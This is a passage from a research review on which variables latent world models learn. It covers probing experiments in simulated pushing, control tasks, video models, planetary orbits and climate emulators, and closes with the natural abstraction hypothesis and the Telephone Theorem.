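A designer can make room in a latent for slow variables, but has to measure which variables it ends up holding. Researchers therefore train world models on systems whose physics they know, freeze the latent, and try to read each quantity from it with a probe. The slowest quantities in these systems are constants, such as an object's mass. Positions change faster, and velocities often change faster still.

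### Constants that no single frame shows

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built PokeWorld, a simulated arena in which a robot finger pushes an object around. The object looks the same in every episode, but its mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change from one episode to the next. Within an episode all three are constant. The object's velocity v obeys

m dv/dt = contact force − γmv + wall force, with contact force = k d^(3/2),

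where d is how far the finger presses into the object. Each constant affects a different part of the motion. A gliding object slows down as exp(−γt), whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a given push changes the velocity. Stiffness makes the peak of the contact force higher and shorter, but it hardly affects where the object goes.

A probe may fail to find a constant because the sensor data held no information about it. To check this, Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate each constant directly from 16 steps of sensor data. They call this network's R² score the recovery reference. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average.

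They then trained JEPA world models that differed only in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. Every model received images and predicted its own latent 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some also received or predicted touch and the finger's own motion. A linear probe read the constants from the predictor's internal state, which summarises the recent history, in stretches where the finger touched the object:

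| Inputs | Predicted besides the latent | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
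| Recovery reference, all sensors | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness became readable when a model had to predict touch, but not when it only received touch as an input. In the model with every input and target, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.00 as the researchers gradually removed the moments of contact from the touch loss.

This follows from the squared-error loss, under which the best prediction is the average outcome given what the predictor knows. Knowing a constant lowers the loss only if it shifts that average, and stiffness shifts the force peak but hardly changes the next image. So a variable doesn't end up in the latent just because it is constant. JEPAs do keep fixed backgrounds, but an encoder can copy those from a single frame, whereas no single frame shows a hidden constant.

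The recovery reference is one network's score, so other models can exceed it. That network scored −0.03 for stiffness from images and actions alone, while the world model that saw only images and predicted touch scored 0.43. This may be because the world model saw the whole picture, including the finger, while the reference network received the object's trajectory extracted from the images. Training a model to output the constants themselves raised the scores to 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness, so the low scores in the table are not due to limited model capacity.

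### Reading a constant and using it

A forecast may ignore a constant that a probe can read, or depend on one that a linear probe reads poorly. To measure dependence, Tan and colleagues regress the forecast on the constant, holding the starting state and the other constants fixed. They do the same for the simulator's true outcome and divide:

S = slope of the forecast / slope of the true outcome.

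The ratio is 1 for a model whose forecasts depend on the constant exactly as the physics does, and 0 for a model that ignores the constant.

Drag gave the most surprising result. It is hard to estimate while the finger is pushing but easy during a free glide, where the reference network scored 0.99 from images alone. The linear probe also did much better on glides, but still scored well below the reference. Yet the model's forecasts of how far a gliding object would travel in 16 steps followed drag almost exactly, with a slope ratio of 1.04, although the forecast distances were too short overall. The probe may have scored lower because drag depends on the ratio between successive speeds, which a weighted sum of speeds can't express.

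But the ratio was about zero in a test that began when the finger released a pushed object. The model seems to forecast by extrapolating a slowdown that is already under way. If it had stored the object's drag from earlier in the episode, it could have used that value at the release too.

The opposite mismatch occurred in a model with extra training targets chosen to make the constants easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps, which is proportional to γ. A probe read drag on glides almost perfectly from this model, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would travel further.

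For mass, the researchers compared the predicted effects of a push and of no force. The extra targets raised the probe's score from 0.10 to 0.48, but the slope ratio rose only from 0.05 to 0.23 and the forecasts did not become more accurate. Even a model given the true mass had a slope ratio of only 0.56.

Part of the problem was the prediction layers' training objective. Tan and colleagues froze the model with the extra targets and trained new prediction layers on the same simulated pushes. Layers trained to predict future latents had a relative error of 0.34, and supplying the true constants lowered it only to 0.33. Layers trained to predict the effect of the push on the object's displacement had an error of 0.19.

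Low error does not prove that a forecast uses mass. On a frozen model without the extra targets, layers trained on the push's effect also reached an error of 0.19, but with a slope ratio of 0.06 instead of 0.60.

Prediction targets also mattered in recordings of a real robot arm with cameras and a force sensor. These recordings have no labels for mass or stiffness, so Tan and colleagues probed for the current force on tasks absent from training. A model that received force and predicted it scored 0.88. One that received force but predicted only latents scored −0.16, whereas the same network had scored 0.91 before any training. A model that had to predict force from images alone scored only −0.21, so a prediction target helps only if the inputs contain enough information about it.

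The PokeWorld models have about five million parameters, and the arena is two-dimensional. Larger models may infer the constants better without special targets. A natural next step is to test a world model with a separate latent that stays fixed for a whole episode.

### Positions and velocities

A single image shows an object's position but not its velocity, and velocity has little effect on the next image. For example, a PokeWorld object that starts gliding at 0.6 length units per second with drag γ = 1 moves only 0.03 units, a third of its radius, in one step of 0.05 seconds, but 0.33 units in 16 steps. A model that predicts only the next step therefore gains little from knowing the velocity precisely. It gains even less from knowing the drag, because raising γ from 0.5 to 4 reduces the distance travelled by only about 0.002 units over one step, compared with 0.25 over 16.

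Training on longer horizons improved the latents. In image-only models, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the position score from 0.85 to 0.99 and the velocity score from 0.30 to 0.64. With a stronger SIGReg penalty, the next-step model barely encoded position, scoring 0.05, while the multi-horizon model scored 0.90. Extra weight on the prediction loss doesn't explain the gain in velocity, because three next-step predictions with the same total weight raised the velocity score only to 0.39 under the weaker penalty.

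In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) found a similar effect in the block-pushing task PushT. LeWorldModel, a JEPA that uses SIGReg, learns to predict one step ahead. Their version predicts each of the next five latents directly from the present latent and the actions in between. A small nonlinear probe recovered the block's angle from the new latent with a mean square error of 0.009, against 0.021 for LeWorldModel. A linear probe did worse on the new latent, with an error of 0.314 against 0.187. The new latent held the angle more precisely but less linearly, so linear probes alone would have wrongly suggested that it held the angle less precisely.

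*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) makes a broader comparison, of three kinds of world model trained on three simulated control tasks. DreamerV3 learns from rewards and from reconstructing its observations, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction, and LeWorldModel uses neither. In Pendulum, an agent swings a pole upright with a motor; in CartPole, it does so by moving a cart; and in Reacher, it brings the tip of a two-part arm to a target. Each model learned either from images or directly from the simulator's state, which includes velocities.

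Nonlinear probes read positions and velocities from the frozen latents. The researchers expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Position errors were between 0 and 7 per cent in most conditions, and velocity errors were between 3 and 22 per cent. Models trained on images did much worse on velocities than models trained on states, but only slightly worse on positions.

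Speed of change alone can't explain this gap, because the angle and angular velocity of a frictionless pole vary at the same rate, as in the oscillator discussed earlier. However, a single image shows only the angle.

### What counts as a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough observations to determine the state. In the notation used so far, with s for the true state, they are:

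- **Dynamics equivariance.** Advancing the latent gives the same result as letting the world advance and encoding what happened, so h(z(t), a(t)) = z(t+1).
- **State sufficiency.** Two equal latents always correspond to equal states, so z = z′ implies s = s′.

This definition requires more than a forecaster usually needs. A latent that holds only a closed set of slow variables can satisfy equivariance, but it isn't faithful because it discards the fast variables. In the running example with e = 0.01, a model that tracks x alone forecasts x very well but fails state sufficiency. The stricter definition makes sense for a model that must support tasks nobody has specified yet.

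They measure departures from equivariance with latent rollout consistency. The model starts from one encoded observation and receives the recorded actions but no further observations. After H steps,

LRC(H) = R² between the predicted latents and the latents encoded from what actually happened.

A perfect model scores 100 per cent on rollout consistency at every horizon, but a collapsed or nearly empty latent could too, so the measure should be used alongside probes. Probes alone can miss errors in a model's transitions. When the researchers planned CartPole's movements with the true simulator and added noise to its transitions, probes still recovered the state perfectly, while both rollout consistency and reward fell.

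For CartPole, they also tested how much of the difficulty came from missing velocities. Some image-based models received the true velocities whenever they encoded an observation, but not during the rollout. Others received one image at a time instead of three. The table gives rollout consistency after 10 steps and the velocity error, both in per cent:

| Input | DreamerV3: consistency | DreamerV3: velocity error | TD-MPC2: consistency | TD-MPC2: velocity error | LeWorldModel: consistency | LeWorldModel: velocity error |
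|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 | 2.3 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8 | 9.5 | 29.6 | 11.5 | 96.7 | 10.2 |
| Images and velocity | 37.9 | 8.1 | 80.8 | 1.9 | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| One image | – | – | 27.7 | 130.6 | 79.4 | 130.4 |
| One image and velocity | – | – | 79.5 | 1.8 | 99.3 | 1.3 |

Supplying the velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts and closed most of the remaining gap for LeWorldModel. DreamerV3 did not benefit, perhaps because the part of its network that makes rollouts never receives the velocity directly. With better latents, LeWorldModel still did not control well, and its reward stayed below 200 in every image-based version, compared with 757 when it learned from states.

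Even when the observations fully contain a variable, it can be too hard for the model to untangle and predict forward in time. In another experiment, the researchers passed CartPole's five state variables through an invertible network, which scrambles them without losing information, before giving them to LeWorldModel. The model solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three.

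### High reward from poor rollouts

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards with image inputs even where their latent rollouts were poor. New observations correct an agent's latent state at every step. TD-MPC2 also plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how much TD-MPC2's latent dynamics contributed by removing its learned policy and reward estimates and planning with the dynamics alone. With long enough planning horizons, models trained on states still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on Pendulum and CartPole, while models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Reacher remained solvable with either type of input because it only requires looking one step ahead.

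In a released 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward was again not clearly related to rollout consistency after 30 steps. Their rank correlation across tasks was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly maximal reward but had a consistency close to zero, even though it learned from states and never had to infer velocities. Consistency was generally lower on tasks with more state variables.

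Most measurements used episodes with random actions, which a trained agent would rarely choose. The researchers repeated the main comparisons on episodes generated by each model's own controller, and the main conclusions held. The results are counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate world model, but the three main tasks are simple and deterministic, so the results don't establish that every latent world model fails this way.

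### Training on longer rollouts

The same group later built a model that does much better. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, changed what the network predicts. Instead of the next latent, it outputs the latent's rate of change f, and each step of a rollout adds that change to the present latent:

predicted z(t + Δt) = z(t) + Δt f(z(t), a(t)).

Like the gated predictor in Slow SVReg, this makes it easy to keep an unchanging quantity constant. World2vec also learns from rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, so its training loss includes the errors that build up along the way. One version prevents collapse with a contrastive loss and another uses SIGReg. Both learn from images of random movements, without rewards, and have about 300,000 parameters.

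| Model | Consistency after 1 second | Reward: Pendulum | Reward: Reacher | Reward: CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| One-step model, contrastive | 51.2% | 3 | 104 | 154 |
| World2vec, SIGReg | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| World2vec, contrastive | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

World2vec clearly learned usable dynamics on two of the three tasks. Its lead on Reacher is less certain, because Schmidt and colleagues report results for the planner that earned the most reward, and the models ran at different rates. The contrastive version scored 618 at 25 steps per second, the rate used by DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. CartPole from images remains unsolved without rewards.

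Training on longer rollouts changed what the latents contained, as well as how well the model predicted them forward in time. In the contrastive version, a nonlinear probe explained 70 per cent of the variance in Reacher's state after one-step training and 96 per cent after ten-step training. For CartPole, the figure rose from 64 per cent with one step to 87 per cent with 20 steps, then fell to 80 per cent with 40.

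The SIGReg version behaved differently on CartPole. Lengthening the training rollout from 1 step to 40 raised its consistency from 0 to 89 per cent, but the probe explained about 38 per cent of the state at every length. The model learned to predict its latent very well, even though that latent left out much of the cart and pole's state.

Even a consistent latent can be of little use for planning. When Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on their own Reacher recordings, its consistency was 95 per cent, but planning with it reached only 15 per cent of the goals. This is probably because the planner considers action sequences unlike the random ones in the recordings, and the model predicts their outcomes poorly.

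Longer training rollouts do not help every design. When Gao and Xu trained the original LeWorldModel on multi-step rollouts, its average success on four tasks fell from 86 to 79 per cent. When it predicted each future latent directly, success rose to 90.5 per cent. world2vec combines a multi-step loss with a predictor of small changes, so the length of training rollouts may matter less than how errors in one step feed into the next.

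Schmidt and colleagues also tried to recover equations from 71 simulated chaotic systems. They scrambled each state into 50 observed numbers and trained models in which the latent's rate of change was a sum of polynomial terms, as in SINDy. For many systems, an affine map, which only stretches, rotates and shifts the latent, recovered most of the true state. Adding noise to the simulated systems raised the median variance explained from about 70 per cent to 97 per cent at the highest noise level, because noise makes the state vary in directions that the undisturbed system rarely explores. These tests used one-step training and gave the method the correct maximum polynomial degree.

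### Large video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied much larger networks trained on video. They trained a separate probe on each layer of V-JEPA 2, which predicts the latents of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs the missing pixels.

The main test videos showed a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, and their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent. These signals were strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output, so anyone who probes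 only the final layer may underestimate what the network has computed.

The network spread direction across many dimensions of its latent. Joseph and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe for direction, removed what it had used, and trained another. In the middle of the network, it took 40 to 50 rounds before probes could no longer read direction. Changing the latent along all of these probe directions set the decoded direction to within half a degree of a chosen angle, while changing it along only one left an error of more than 80 degrees.

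The direction of motion is a single angle, but the network may use dozens of dimensions for it because it holds many copies and nonlinear functions of that angle, as JEPAs apparently do with the score in Pong. Still, the result makes it harder to find a clean list of state variables inside such a network. The parts of the latent that encode direction also overlapped no more than random subspaces would with the parts that separate possible from impossible events. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network computes physical quantities separately for different purposes and has no shared set of state variables like that of a physics engine.

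Identifying direction and detecting impossible events depended on some of the same attention connections. When the researchers blocked attention between image patches close together in space and time, at the depth where direction appears, the probe's R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and its accuracy on impossible events fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Recognition of objects in still images hardly changed.

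These experiments use short clips, and the one-ball videos last only two-thirds of a second. The steering experiment changed what a probe read from the latent but did not test whether the model's forecast of the ball's path also changed.

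## Conserved and very slow quantities in long forecasts

A probe can show that a latent encodes a quantity at one moment, but in a long rollout the model must also carry that quantity forward correctly. Conserved quantities, of which a planet's orbit has several, make these errors easy to spot because their values should stay the same.

### Three constants and a clock

Picture a light planet moving round a fixed sun in a plane. Its state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, and in general all four change continually. Its energy and angular momentum stay constant, and so does the ellipse along which it moves. Write r for the distance from the sun, v for the speed, M for the sun's mass, G for the gravitational constant, and a and b for half the length and half the width of the ellipse. Per unit of the planet's mass,

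energy = v²/2 − GM/r = −GM/(2a)

(angular momentum)² = GMb²/a.

Energy therefore determines a, and angular momentum then determines b. The third constant is the direction of the ellipse's long axis. The only number left is the planet's place on the ellipse, which we can express as the time since its closest approach to the sun. A forecast at any horizon uses the same three constants, and only this time changes.

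A body's position along its orbit changes quickly, but if the orbit is undisturbed, that position can be predicted far ahead from the starting position and the period. The forecast drifts only if the semi-major axis, a, is slightly wrong. The period is proportional to a^(3/2), so a 1 per cent error in a makes the period wrong by about 1.5 per cent. After ten orbits, the forecast position is off by about 15 per cent of an orbit. The forecast ellipse is still nearly right, so it stays useful long after the forecast position has become worthless.

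### Accurate orbits without Newton's forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The training data were the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. The transformer predicted the next positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

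They then checked whether it treats two orbits as alike when their Newtonian states are alike. Their inductive bias probe looks at how a model generalises from small invented tasks:

1. Invent tasks whose correct answers depend only on the true state. For the orbits, there were 100 tasks, each a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small dataset for each task and record its predictions for other inputs.
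3. For each pair of inputs, average the squared difference between the two predictions over all the tasks.
4. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results pair by pair.

Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer often made different predictions for two orbits in almost the same state, and nearly equal predictions for two orbits in very different states.

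Vafa and colleagues tested the transformer more directly by having it predict the gravitational force on each planet. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it still predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to summarise its force predictions. The search produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time.

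The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair. The oracle was given the planet's mass, but the transformer could hardly infer it from positions, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. That doesn't explain why three of the five laws leave out distance, which can be inferred from the positions.

Results for the board game Othello suggest that the transformer may have learned only the parts of the state it needed for its next prediction. Sequence models trained on lists of Othello moves nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned such models to output the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The models also tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves. Training on the next move had rewarded the models for tracking only as much of the state as that prediction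 required.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the coordinate bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the released transformer, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Distances and forces computed from such imprecise coordinates would be unreliable. In experiments on simple sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for the network to learn their arrangement equally well.

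The obvious remedy is to give the network continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up during a rollout until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every training set size.

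These changes produced accurate orbits, but which physical quantities the network represented depended on how many past positions it could see. Liu and colleagues trained networks on single planets orbiting a sun of fixed mass and looked for linear readouts in every layer. The table gives the best R² for the force and for the ellipse, which they described by a, b and a vector pointing along the long axis:

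| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's law explains the top row. For a short time step Δt, and with **r** for the planet's position relative to the sun,

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) − Δt² GM**r**(now)/r³.

The last term is the gravitational acceleration. A network given only two positions can hardly avoid computing it, because the other terms just extend a straight line.

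A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. This network's long forecasts were more accurate, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to greater robustness against noise. A rough calculation supports their explanation. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1, the speed is also 1. If two positions 0.2 time units apart each have an error of 0.01, the speed computed from them is typically wrong by about 7 per cent. The estimate of the semi-major axis a is then wrong by about 14 per cent and the period by about 21 per cent. A fit to 100 positions averages out most of this error.

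The result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The sun's mass never varied, so the network didn't need to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence also comes from linear probes, and the PokeWorld experiments showed that a forecast may not depend on a quantity that a probe can read. Still, changing one design choice swapped which variables were easiest to read, which is hard to explain if the probes only found accidental correlations.

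### When something disturbs the orbit

The ellipse-fitting network tracks the slowest variables in the system, which are the right ones for a long forecast of an undisturbed orbit. Liu and colleagues still consider the force-based network the better model of the physics, and they speculate that only a model of that kind could handle situations unlike its training data.

Suppose a spacecraft on a circular orbit briefly fires its engine and gains 5 per cent in speed. Its semi-major axis a rises by 11 per cent and its period by 18 per cent. A model that continues the old circle predicts that the craft will return to the same point after one old period, but the return takes 18 per cent longer. New observations don't help at once, because the window of 100 positions still contains points from the old orbit. A model that computes forces from two positions recovers as soon as both come from after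 the burn, because the burn changed the craft's velocity but not the law of gravity.

A third body is harder for both models, because it adds a force at every step that was absent from their training data. Since forces can be added together and ellipses can't, a designer who knows where the third body is can account for it in the force-based model by adding its pull to the sun's.

If the disturbance is weak, the best approach combines the two. The constants of the ellipse become slow variables, and the forces determine how they drift. Mercury's ellipse, for example, turns by about 0.16 degrees a century, mostly because of the other planets' pull. This has almost no effect on a forecast of Mercury's position next year, but a forecast for the next ten thousand years has to include it.

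So one can't say which variables are physically relevant without giving a horizon and a list of possible interventions. For a hundred undisturbed orbits, the list is the ellipse and the clock. For a spacecraft with an engine, it must include position, velocity and whatever determines the forces. An audit that checked only for forces would mark down the long-context network, although it made the better long forecasts. (The Telephone Theorem, which the next section discusses, also gives conserved quantities a special role.)

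### Correcting a learned invariant

A model may represent a conserved quantity and still let it drift during a rollout. Bao found this in DreamerV3 models trained only on video of a frictionless pendulum (*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, 2026).

Bao searched the frozen latent for a function C that stays constant within each video but differs between videos. The candidates were polynomials of up to fourth degree in 12 directions of the latent, and the score to minimise was

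average variance of C within a video / total variance of C.

As in TICA, this leads to a generalised eigenvalue problem, so one calculation ranks all the candidates. Constancy alone can't distinguish energy from its square, for example, so Bao chose among the leading candidates by how well they fitted the latent's motion. The search did not use the pendulum's true angle, speed or energy.

In three trained models, the resulting function had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy. That alone proves little, because the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained networks. Models trained on a pendulum with friction, which has no conserved energy, were a better control. The search found nothing comparable in them. Variance within videos was at least 98 per cent of the total on held-out data, compared with at most 1.2 per cent for models trained on the frictionless pendulum.

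C stayed nearly constant while the models received real frames, but drifted when they predicted on their own. Latent rollout consistency would register such drift only as part of the total error. Bao corrected it directly by adjusting the latent z after every predicted step:

new z = z − α (C(z) − C at the start) ∇C / ‖∇C‖².

The gradient ∇C is the direction in which C changes fastest, and α sets how much of the drift to remove. With α = 0.4, the pixel error over 50 steps fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three models. Holding random polynomials constant instead of C usually made forecasts worse, raising the error by a median of 53.9 per cent.

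The gain is small, and the function and the correction used the same 52 videos. In one of the three models, some random constraints worked better than the learned one, and the best random one cut the error by 21.9 per cent. The experiment still supports the idea that energy drift contributes to rollout error, but most of the error has other causes. One may be timing, since a pendulum can have the right energy but be at the wrong angle.

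### The ocean in climate emulators

Climate emulators have the same problem on a larger scale. The atmosphere's starting state helps predict the weather for only about two weeks, but the ocean below the surface stores heat for much longer. This stored heat affects El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every two to seven years.

*A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation* (Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DLESyM, an emulator that tracks nine atmospheric variables but only one ocean variable, sea surface temperature. It ran for 1,000 simulated years with negligible drift and produced realistic storms throughout. Its El Niños returned about every four years, a realistic interval, but they were too weak. In *DLESyM-Ocean*, Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues (2026) think this is likely because the emulator doesn't track the upper ocean's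 heat content and motion. Their new ocean model adds subsurface conditions and sea ice.

An experiment by Hua, Karamperidou and Meng (2025), in *Extratropical Atmospheric Circulation Response to ENSO in Deep Learning Pacific Pacemaker Experiments*, is consistent with this. They forced DLESyM's tropical Pacific to follow observed temperatures, and the model's atmosphere outside the tropics responded too strongly. So the atmosphere does react to El Niño when one is present in the ocean, but the experiment doesn't cover the tropical winds that help El Niño grow.

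Other emulators also represent the deeper ocean. SamudrACE, built by Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025), couples a learned atmosphere model to a learned ocean model with 19 levels. FASST, from Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman (2026), uses a physics-based ocean model but replaces the atmosphere and sea ice models with neural networks.

| Emulator | Ocean state | Long run | El Niño |
|---|---|---|---|
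| DLESyM | Surface temperature | 1,000 years, negligible drift | Four-year cycle, too weak |
| SamudrACE | Learned, 19 levels | 200 years, stable | Three-year peak, slightly too weak |
| FASST | Full physical model | 140 years, stable after year 31 | Standard deviation 0.62 K, against 1.02 K in the reference model |

SamudrACE comes closest, which suggests that the subsurface ocean helps. But it has too little variability on time scales longer than four years, and *A Deep Learning Earth System Model Simulation of Indian Monsoon* (2026) found that SamudrACE's El Niño was weaker over 126 years than in observations or its parent model. Duncan and colleagues don't know the cause. More data may help, since the El Niño variability of their ocean emulator improved markedly when the training data increased from 80 to 160 years, after most average errors had stopped falling.

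A missing ocean state can't be the only problem, because FASST has a complete ocean and its El Niño is still weak. Aggarwal and colleagues note similarly weak El Niños in other hybrids, including the one in *ACE2-NEMO* (Antonio, Strommen and colleagues, 2026).

FASST eliminates the atmosphere as a fast variable. The atmosphere has no memory of its own, and every six hours a network computes winds and heat fluxes from sunlight, sea ice and the current and previous day's sea-surface temperature. This keeps the global mean surface temperature at 291.30 K, compared with 291.25 K in the reference model. But a network trained on squared error predicts the average wind for given ocean conditions, and this one captured only 63 to 73 per cent of the variance in wind stress. The remaining variance resembles the noise term in the Mori–Zwanzig equation, and omitting it may remove some of the random gusts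 that help start El Niño.

Including a slow variable also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to predict it. Temperature anomalies in the deep ocean are only about a thousandth of a degree, so they add almost nothing to an ordinary squared-error loss. *Samudra 2* (Yuan, Rusak and colleagues, 2026) gave each variable at each depth a loss weight that rises as its prediction error falls, up to 20 times the smallest weight. Together with a wider network, this raised the R² for upper-ocean mean temperature from 0.56 to 0.87 over an eight-year rollout. Below 2,000 metres, R² improved from −111 to −16, which is still far worse than always predicting the average.

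All these long runs kept the climate's outside influences fixed. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested an intervention by suddenly quadrupling carbon dioxide. Their emulator joins a learned atmosphere to a slab ocean, a single layer of well-mixed water whose temperature follows from the heat it gains and loses. An extra watt per square metre warms a slab 50 metres deep by only about 0.16 K a year, so the ocean takes years to adjust. The emulator reached the correct final climate, but its learned atmosphere warmed much too quickly and violated conservation of energy on the way, probably because the training simulations covered only climates in equilibrium. In those simulations, the ocean had already warmed to match each level of carbon dioxide, so the network could infer the climate from carbon dioxide without relying on the ocean's temperature.

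## Whether different learners should settle on the same variables

Two networks forecast the same orbits, but the ellipse was easy to read from one and the force from the other. AI safety researchers want to know how common such differences are, because people state goals and warnings in their own variables, such as the temperature of a reactor. If an AI's latent has a variable that corresponds to that temperature, an engineer can set a limit on it, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the AI forecasts a breach. If the AI tracks the reactor through other variables, someone has to translate the limit into those variables first and may get it wrong without noticing.

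The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the translation should often be easy. The LessWrong page *Natural Abstraction* quotes his natural abstraction hypothesis from a 2021 post. The hypothesis is that, for most systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, that these small summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use roughly the same summaries.

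A variable can matter for prediction without every learner finding it. In PokeWorld, an object's stiffness is a single number that shapes every collision, yet world models that didn't have to predict touch failed to learn it. Learners can also agree for reasons unrelated to such a variable. Two networks, for example, might agree only because they trained on the same photographs.

### The Telephone Theorem

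Wentworth's best-known mathematical argument for the claim about the world takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M0 be the first message, or the full state of a physical system at the start, and let M1, M2 and so on be its successors. They form a Markov chain, so each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. By the data processing inequality, information about M0 can't increase along the chain:

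I(M0; M1) ≥ I(M0; M2) ≥ I(M0; M3) ≥ ...

It can't fall below zero either, so it has to level off somewhere. The theorem describes what carries the information that remains. Leon Lang gives an exact version for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. The step from n to n + 1 loses no information about M0 if and only if there are functions f_n and f_(n+1) such that

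f_n(M_n) = f_(n+1)(M_(n+1)) with probability 1,

and each function keeps everything its own message reveals about M0.

The proof uses the posterior, which is the probability distribution over M0 that someone would infer from a message. Because the chain is Markov, the information lost in one step is

I(M0; M_n) − I(M0; M_(n+1)) = I(M0; M_n | M_(n+1)).

If this loss is zero, M_n adds nothing about M0 once M_(n+1) is known. The Markov property already guarantees the reverse, that M_(n+1) adds nothing once M_n is known. So the posterior over M0 is the same given either message or both, for every pair of messages that can occur together. This posterior is the conserved quantity f. Conversely, if conserved functions carry all the information about M0, the posteriors agree and the loss is zero.

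In an endless chain, the losses can't add up to more than the information present at the first step, so they shrink towards zero and the posteriors of successive steps draw together. Suppose the message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each player passes it on wrongly with a small probability:

| Chance of an error per step | Eigenvalue | Bits left after 1 step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
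|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.013 | almost 0 |

The eigenvalue column is the link to slow variables. A function f that keeps its value at every step is a conserved quantity and has eigenvalue 1. An eigenvalue of 0.999 preserves nothing in the infinite limit, just like an eigenvalue of 0, but it preserves most of the bit over 100 steps. With a finite horizon, the list of variables can therefore include those with eigenvalues close to 1, and the horizon determines how close they must be. A variable needs an eigenvalue of about 0.993 to keep half its correlation over 100 steps.

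The theorem also covers conserved functions that depend on the time step. A planet's position on an undisturbed orbit keeps changing, but subtracting the elapsed time from its place in the cycle gives a constant. Variables that cycle like this have eigenvalues that have absolute value 1 but are not equal to 1.

### From the theorem to the hypothesis

The infinite limit, taken literally, rules out most of what a forecaster wants to know. Information about where a sphere diffusing in a dish started is lost in the limit, although the sphere's position is the most useful thing to know for a one-second forecast. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in the appendix to *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, suggest looking instead for plateaus, periods when information about the starting state hardly falls. For the particle in two large wells, each divided into two small ones, the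 information about its starting well would, with weak noise, stay near two bits until the particle began to cross the low barriers, and then near one bit until it began to cross the high one. Such a plateau requires a spectral gap.

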